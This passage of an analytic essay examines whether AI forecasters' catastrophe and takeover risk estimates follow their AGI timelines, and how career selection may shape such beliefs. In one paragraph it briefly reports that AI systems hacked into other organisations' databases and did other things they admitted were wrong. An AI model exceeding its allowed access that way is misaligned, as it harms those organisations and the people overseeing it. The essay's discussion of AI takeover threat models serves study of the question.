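Their estimate of overall risk by 2040 nearly doubles, although they consider AGI exactly as dangerous as before. To find out whether they think earlier AGI is more dangerous, we need their conditional risk estimate. We also need people who change their minds, which the participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration hardly did.

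### What an expert panel says about speed and risk

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions the same AI experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public, for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the panel's eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answered on Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10.

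According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's answers changed by less than a point.

These are changes within the same people, but a technology as important as agriculture could be wonderful or terrible, so a higher score doesn't mean more worry. The same wave also covered AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

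- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The wave did not repeat a question about catastrophe, so we can't tell from it whether anyone's risk estimate changed along with their timeline.

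#### The same people, two speeds

The ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June, approached the matter more directly. The institute asked panelists how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe if progress up to 2030 was slow, and how likely if it was rapid. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe meant the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

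| AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts therefore link risk to the speed of AI progress. Optimists and pessimists gave the same main reason, that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether AI would end up killing a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

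Nearly all the extra worry in the rapid scenario appears to be about AI, so general gloom doesn't seem to explain it. A darker mood should also have made people more worried about pandemics and nuclear war. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow scenario and about two-thirds in the rapid one. In the slow scenario, dividing the 2% risk from AI by 30% gives a total risk of roughly 7%, of which about 5 points come from other causes. In the rapid scenario the total was 15%, which also leaves about 5 points for other causes. This calculation is approximate because medians don't combine exactly.

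Part of the fivefold gap arises because powerful AI is less likely to arrive by 2100 in the slow scenario. Suppose it is certain to arrive by then in the rapid scenario and has a 60% chance in the slow one (an invented figure, somewhat below the panel's overall 80%). The risk if it arrives is then 10% in the rapid scenario and about 3% (2% ÷ 60%) in the slow one. On these numbers, the typical expert thinks early AGI is about three times as dangerous as late AGI. The true ratio may be smaller, because AGI that arrives in 2080 has only twenty years to cause a catastrophe before the forecast's 2100 deadline.

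One critic of the panel complained that even its slow scenario describes something close to AGI. If panelists read it that way, the table compares fast progress with very fast progress, and a wider range of speeds might have produced a bigger gap. On the other hand, people asked the same question about two scenarios may feel they should give different answers. The question also covers only deaths, so it leaves out a future in which AI takes control and nearly everyone survives.

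We can use the table to predict how much a real change of mind should matter. Take someone who gives the median answers, and leave out the panel's middle scenario. If they raise the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 50%, their risk by 2100 should rise from 3.6% to 6%:

- Before: 20% × 10% + 80% × 2% = 3.6%
- After: 50% × 10% + 50% × 2% = 6%

That is a large relative increase, but this person's risk estimate would still be far lower than Amodei's. Nobody has yet checked whether panelists who shorten their timelines revise their risk estimates by this much.

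#### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2026

Superforecasters' estimates can be compared over a longer period, though not for the same individuals. The institute's 2022 tournament included 80 superforecasters, whose median estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe of about this size were 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. In the panel's ninth wave, the medians were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%.

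Over four years, the estimate for 2030 rose tenfold while the other two hardly changed. During that time, AI advanced much faster than superforecasters had predicted on at least one prominent test, the mathematics olympiad. We would expect this pattern if people had decided that any danger might come sooner but was not much greater overall. It could also result from who happened to take part.

### Paul Christiano's dates and risks

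Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In 2023 he published an unusually detailed set of estimates, in which "powerful AI" meant AI that could make human labour obsolete:

- 22%: AI takes over. Systems built by humans account for 15 points of this, and later systems built by AI for the other 7.
- 20%: most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, from a takeover or for other reasons.
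- 46%: humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years, in one way or another.

In an interview the same year he gave very powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

Three years later, Christiano's timelines were far shorter. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in the next year if developers do not slow down. He said the risk of an AI takeover in that year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers go full speed ahead. A week earlier, in a series of lectures in Toronto described by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he had called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible.

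His near-term risk estimate has clearly followed his timelines. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030. Multiplying that by his 22% takeover estimate gives a risk of about 3% by 2030. He now puts that risk at about 50% by late 2029 on the fastest path.

It is harder to say whether he now thinks powerful AI is more dangerous once it exists. Earlier dates alone can't turn 22% into a coin flip, because even if powerful AI were certain to arrive within three years, the risk would still be at most 22%. But the 22% allowed for realistic efforts to prevent a takeover, while the coin flip assumes that developers rush. In 2023 he also put the risk from systems built by humans at about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent a takeover. Rushing isn't the same as making no effort, but the coin flip could reflect much the same belief about a careless world, applied to an earlier date.

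Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, favours something like that reading. He finds the world Christiano describes remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, except for the timing. Christiano warned in 2023 that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next without having learned anything, so only a large change in his numbers means much.

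Much of the news that influenced the OpenAI board member was about the speed of AI progress. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's findings. He also had a separate worry about security. Unsophisticated intruders had recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he feared that if a company slowed down for safety, someone could steal its methods and race ahead.

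That worry shows how, in his view, an earlier date can make AI more dangerous. He thinks fixing the security problem would take at least months, and possibly 6 to 12. Companies could fix it in time if superintelligence were twenty years away, so it would hardly affect his risk estimate, but it is alarming if superintelligence might arrive within a year.

### A writer who scored the same claims twice

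Liam Robins, who blogs about AI, has left the clearest record of an individual changing his mind. In June 2025 he went through the podcaster Liron Shapira's list of claims that are possible reasons not to expect doom. He gave nine of them a probability and combined these into a model of the risk. He repeated the exercise in August 2026, and *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) compares the results.

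His headline figure had risen from 3.38% to 17.42%, but only three of the nine probabilities had changed. The last column below comes from rebuilding his calculation, which reproduces both of his published totals, and then changing one claim at a time:

| Claim | 2025 | 2026 | Model's risk after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 37.5% |
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% | 42.0% |
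| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% | 46.9% |
| People could spot and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 30% | 42.2% |

He left the other six alone, including his 20% for the claim that researchers can find a way to align superintelligence.

The two changes unrelated to dates almost cancelled out, and the year's incidents contributed to both. AI systems had hacked into other organisations' databases and done other things they admitted were wrong, which made him doubt that smarter AI would be kinder. But the incidents were small and public, and companies and officials reacted, so he became more hopeful that people would notice a dangerous system in time.

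Dividing each total by his chance of AGI by 2040 gives the risk if it arrives:

- 2025: 37.5% ÷ 85% ≈ 44%
- 2026: 42.2% ÷ 95% ≈ 44%

Robins's model became more alarming only because he now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive by 2040. He considers AGI just as dangerous as before.

#### Where the other 12 points came from

The model's total rose by less than 5 points, but his headline figure rose by 14. The reason is that he changed how much weight to give other people's opinions. In 2025 he multiplied the model's result by 0.09, because past prophecies of doom had failed, superforecasters gave low numbers, and AI developers and governments seemed calm. In 2026 he dropped this approach and took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' 0.88% by 2050 and 40% on his own model:

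- 2025: 37.5% × 0.09 ≈ 3.4%
- 2026: 60% × 0.88% + 40% × 42.2% ≈ 17.4%

His new answers would have produced 3.8% with the old method, and his old answers would have produced 15.5% with the new one. His changed views about AI therefore account for at most two points of the rise.

Fast progress may still have affected the other 12 points indirectly. He trusted superforecasters less partly because they had badly underestimated AI's chances at the mathematics olympiad, and he reasoned that people who were so wrong about capabilities could be equally wrong about risk. Hedden would call this higher-order evidence, because it was about the forecasters rather than about AGI.

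The starting figure was also too unstable to justify two decimal places. In a conversation Shapira recorded in July 2025, weeks after the first scoring, Robins's estimate rose from about 3% to 8%.

### Shorter timelines without a new risk estimate

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, revised its timelines three times in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

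The large jump in timelines came in November. Until then Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now he and his coauthors on the update all expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They took METR's estimates to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

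Lifland and colleagues wrote in the same update that using a misaligned AI researcher to build still better AI would put humanity in "an extremely bad position". They gave no probability for this, and the opinion was not new. In September 2025, when his median date for AGI was 2029, Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the default path would have terrible consequences unless people got extremely lucky. We can't tell from the November update whether Kokotajlo's or Lifland's risk estimate changed.

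Kokotajlo's older figures suggest that his risk estimate doesn't depend much on his timeline. When he reviewed Carlsmith's report, he gave APS systems a 77% chance by 2070 and put the overall risk at 65%. By September 2025 he gave AGI an 80–90% chance within a decade, and Growiec and Prettner list his risk estimate as 70%. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ and the 70% may be older than their 2026 paper. Still, his risk estimate rose by about five points while his timeline shortened by decades. His estimate also had less room to rise than most people's because it was already at 65%.

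A debate later in November gives another reason to expect this. The AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, describes another crux between them: how well AIs would treat people they vastly outnumber and outthink, and whether the pleasant behaviour of current AIs is any guide to this. Even if Erdil adopted Kokotajlo's dates, that disagreement would remain.

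#### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, also reviewed Carlsmith's report. In about July 2021, he put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 25% and the overall risk at 0.5%. He expected people to correct failures much more easily than Carlsmith thought they would. He believed a disaster would require either many AI systems deceiving people in the same way for a long time, or AI suddenly leaping far ahead.

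By June 2024 his timeline had changed completely. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that automated AI research could then compress a decade of progress into a year or less. He called the control of superhuman AI an unsolved but solvable problem, and warned that failure could easily be catastrophic. That warning is about how bad a failure would be, and the essay gives no probability to compare with his earlier 0.5%.

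By his own 2021 reasoning, the risk should have gone up, because he had come to expect something close to the sudden leap he once thought a disaster might require. But he might also have become more optimistic about alignment, and without a second risk estimate we can't say which change was larger.

### How the cases sort

The answer depends on which risk we mean, so the table separately lists the risk by a fixed date and the risk if powerful AI arrives.

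| Case | Did risk by a fixed date follow? | Did risk given arrival follow? |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, asked about two speeds | Yes | Probably |
| Christiano, 2023 to 2026 | Yes | Can't tell |
| Robins, 2025 to 2026 | Yes, slightly | No |
| Kokotajlo, review to 2025 | Barely | Apparently not |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, November 2026 | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Aschenbrenner, 2021 to 2024 | Can't tell | Can't tell |

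The only fairly good evidence that people consider early AGI more dangerous in itself comes from experts' answers to a hypothetical question. Only Robins's figures allow an exact check, and they show no such link.

All five men moved towards earlier dates, so these cases don't show what happens to risk estimates when someone's timelines get longer. Such a case would be a useful test, because alarming incidents could not explain a fall in someone's risk estimate. If a forecaster pushed AGI back from 2030 to 2045 after a slow year and lowered the risk they assign to AGI itself, the extra time would be the most likely reason.

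## Could the choice of career produce these combinations?

The best-known people with mixed positions nearly all work on AI. Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen, who fear AGI but expect it later than most of their colleagues do, are safety researchers. Amodei and Musk, who expect it soon and think it will probably go well, run AI companies. People choose such careers partly because of their beliefs about AI. This *selection effect* alone can make a combination of beliefs common in a profession, even if the beliefs have no connection to each other.

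### How joining a field can link unrelated beliefs

*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prestigious school that picks pupils for academic and sporting ability. The two abilities are almost unrelated in the general population but strongly negatively related among the pupils, because a pupil who is weak in one probably got in by being good at the other. This is known as Berkson's paradox, or collider bias.

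Beliefs about AI can behave in the same way. Suppose people give AGI a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving by 2050, and put the risk of catastrophe if it arrives at 5%, 20% or 50%. All nine combinations are equally common, so someone's timeline says nothing about their conditional risk. People go into AI safety only if their overall risk, the product of the two numbers, is at least 10% (in bold):

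| Chance of AGI by 2050 | Conditional risk 5% | Conditional risk 20% | Conditional risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 4% | **10%** |
| 50% | 2.5% | **10%** | **25%** |
| 90% | 4.5% | **18%** | **45%** |

Five combinations remain. Everyone in the field who expects AGI late puts the conditional risk at 50%, because nobody with late timelines and a lower figure had enough reason to join. Those who expect it sooner are split between 20% and 50%. The correlation between the two beliefs is zero in the whole population but about −0.30 among safety researchers. A visitor to the field would meet many people like Ben, and might wrongly conclude that late timelines make people more worried.

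The four combinations outside the field also have a negative correlation, of about −0.50. Yet the safety researchers average a 60% chance of AGI by 2050 and a conditional risk of 38%, against 45% and about 9% for everyone else. The cut-off therefore makes short timelines and high risk appear to go together when the two groups are compared, but makes the opposite appear true in a survey within either group.

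#### Do real safety researchers fit the example?

Among the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, those who expected AGI sooner gave slightly higher risk estimates, so this reversal did not appear. But selection may have hidden a much stronger link among people in general. Suppose two-thirds of the population hold one of the three matching combinations (20/5, 50/20 or 90/50) and the rest are spread evenly over the other six. The correlation is then about 0.50 in the population but only 0.28 among those who pass the 10% cut-off, which is close to the strength of the link in the survey.

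It is also compatible with no selection effect, because the result depends on how people decide whether to join AI safety. Griffith and colleagues note that two unrelated causes stay unrelated in a sample if their effects on the chance of entering it multiply exactly. If someone's chance of joining were proportional to their estimate of overall risk, with no cut-off, a person who put the conditional risk at 20% would be four times as likely to join as one who put it at 5%, whatever their timeline. The mix of risk estimates would shift by the same amount in every timeline group, and no correlation would appear. People who care equally about a catastrophe in 2040 and one in 2090 might also ignore the date when deciding, which would leave the two beliefs unrelated too. The −0.30 is therefore only an example of what selection could produce.

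### Who starts an AI company?

Anna, who expects AGI soon and thinks it survivable, has the most reason to build it. Suppose people start an AI company only if they think there is at least a 70% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 without a catastrophe. Of the nine combinations, two qualify:

- 90% × 95% ≈ 86%
- 90% × 80% = 72%

The next highest combination, a 50% chance of AGI with a 5% risk, reaches only 47.5%. All the founders therefore expect AGI soon and put the risk at 20% or less, although only 22% of the population holds either combination. Even if only one person in a thousand held them, all the founders would still have views like Anna's.

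Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think something like this happened. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people who understood the threat didn't start AI companies, and that those who did had convinced themselves it would be fine. They add that anyone who founds a bold new company is likely to overrate its chances. Their evidence includes conversations with many of the founders beforehand, but both men have long opposed these companies.

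The founders' statements only partly fit the theory. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Musk said that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it would happen whether or not he took part, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Someone who believes that AGI is coming anyway can decide to build it even if they think it very dangerous. The choice of career therefore seems to select for short timelines more reliably than for low concern about the danger.

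Other evidence supports the idea that when people expect AGI affects whether they work on it. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, found in an early analysis, *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, that people working specifically on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. This could be because people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it. But AGI researchers might also have known more or been engaging in wishful thinking, and AI Impacts could not rule out either.

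Selection continues after people are hired. Suppose a company has ten employees, and eight put the risk at 10% while two put it at 50%. The average estimate is 18%. If the two worried employees resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic, the average falls to 10% even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Does the job change the belief?

A different explanation is that people's work shapes what they believe, or at least what they say. The head of an AI company has a fortune that depends on the company's success, colleagues to be loyal to, and customers and regulators to reassure. Safety researchers have an incentive to warn of danger because their funding depends on others taking it seriously, though many could earn more by building AI.

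Company heads have incentives both to reassure people about AI and to warn of its dangers. *The psychology of AI doom*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that talk of danger attracts investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Such talk also gets attention and lets a company present itself as the safe alternative. If self-interest can explain both reassurance and alarm, we can't use a leader's interests to predict which they will express.

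Comparing companies is more informative. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind warn about extinction, while most chief executives of the technology giants, including those of Nvidia and Meta, dismiss or play down the risk. If warnings were mainly a way to sell AI, Nvidia would have much the same reason to issue them. Selection explains the difference more easily, because people who already took AGI seriously founded the specialised labs, while most of the giants began with other products.

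The warnings are also older than the companies. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that worries about extinction go back decades, although chief executives may sometimes exaggerate them to promote their products.

#### Separating the two explanations

Surveys taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. Field found that safety researchers mostly wanted AGI built "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided and some wanted it quickly. Working in industry may have made people keener on AGI, or industry may have attracted people who were already keen.

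Researchers need random assignment to isolate the effect of a role, and debating competitions assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed experienced debaters who had to argue for a side they had not chosen. The debaters became more inclined to believe facts that favoured their side, and more confident that it was right. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of argument with the other side and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020), an article about the project, points out that the debaters' earlier opinions can't explain the result because their sides were assigned at random.

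People can come to believe what their role requires them to argue, even without a salary or shares at stake. A chief executive who argues for building AI every week for ten years could be affected far more than a debater. But a chief executive also sees a lot of evidence that could change their mind.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 allows a rough comparison between selection and persuasion. Soares spoke about his book, then took questions from the audience and from the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's estimates of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023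 averaged 16.2%.

The audience therefore differed from AI researchers by 34 percentage points before Soares had said anything, and the event added only 6. Selection doesn't explain all 34 points. People answering the Harvard survey had to assume that companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised their answers, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023. An hour of discussion is also a much weaker influence than a career. Still, the people who chose to come were already very worried, and few of them could have had a financial reason to be.

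Kestin and Soares mention that career selection could also push AI researchers' estimates down, since people who think a technology will kill everyone may avoid working on it. If so, the researchers' lower average is no more neutral than the audience's higher one.

#### People who change jobs

If someone stated their views before taking a job, we can check whether the job changed those views. Altman's 2015 warning allows such a check. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's website, contrasts the warning with his testimony to Congress in 2023, when he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity but not extinction. The omission looks like an attempt to protect his company. In the same year, however, he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so he may have changed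 his message to suit his audience without changing his mind.

Joe Carlsmith left a much fuller record. He had published a step-by-step estimate of the risk years before he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he worried that the company might be an echo chamber, and that his salary and shares might bias him. He and Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI but would need approval to write about his work there. He also said he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at the company.

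Carlsmith's case counts against any simple theory of selection, because he joined Anthropic despite being more worried than his new colleagues. His estimate also gives us a baseline. If he made a new estimate after several years at the company and it was lower, the job might have influenced him, though he might also have learned something reassuring there. He declined to promise that his views would not move towards those of his colleagues, since he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions.

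Dissent inside the labs is harder to explain by motive. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic and so has many of the same incentives as Amodei, but he publicly supported Coxon's warning. Money and loyalty may still influence how people at the company speak, or how much evidence they need before they object, but they clearly don't determine what everyone there believes.

### What selection does and doesn't undermine

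If selection is strong, we can infer little about how common a combination of views is elsewhere from how many people in one profession hold it. Agreement within the profession is also weaker evidence that a view is correct. Ten lab leaders who all think AGI is survivable are not ten independent confirmations if anyone who thought otherwise would have turned the job down.

Testimony is similarly weaker evidence when the person giving it has a motive to believe it. Amodei's 25% estimate rests partly on judgement that outsiders can't reconstruct, so anyone who adopts it because he knows the technology well should allow that his role may have influenced it.

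Neither problem affects an argument that people can check for themselves. The case for trial and error depends on whether lessons from one model carry over to the next, and Belrose and Pope made much of the same case without running a company. Whether Byrnes's fear of brain-like AI is justified depends on how such a system would learn, which his choice of career doesn't affect. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in defence of the alarmed side when they say that whether warnings are profitable has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

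### What sample would avoid the problem?

A large survey of AI researchers can avoid some kinds of selection. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, offering them payment and not mentioning risk in the invitation. About 15% took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey reports that people who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as the whole group, 5%. That figure therefore can't be due to worried researchers being especially keen to answer.

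Asking the people who didn't reply is a more direct check, but it rarely works. Müller and Bostrom tried it for the 2012 and 2013 survey they report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They chose 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email, but only three answered, too few to show whether non-respondents thought differently from respondents.

Even a perfect response rate wouldn't remove career selection, because everyone on the list had already chosen to work on AI. A better sample would be people who haven't chosen yet, such as a random selection of first-year university students. Researchers would ask each student to estimate the chance of AGI by 2050 and, separately, the risk if it arrives, then repeat the questions for ten years. If the students who later joined AI companies had been less worried from the start, that would be selection. If they started out as worried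 as classmates who took other jobs but later became less worried than those classmates, that would point to the effect of the work, or of what they learned there. The sample would have to be very large. If one student in a hundred joined an AI company, 10,000 students would yield only about 100 useful cases.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already has part of this design, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so asking for detailed probabilities is practical. They had chosen their careers before the first survey, but some will probably change jobs while on the panel. Comparing their answers before and after a move from a university to an AI company would be a small version of the same test.
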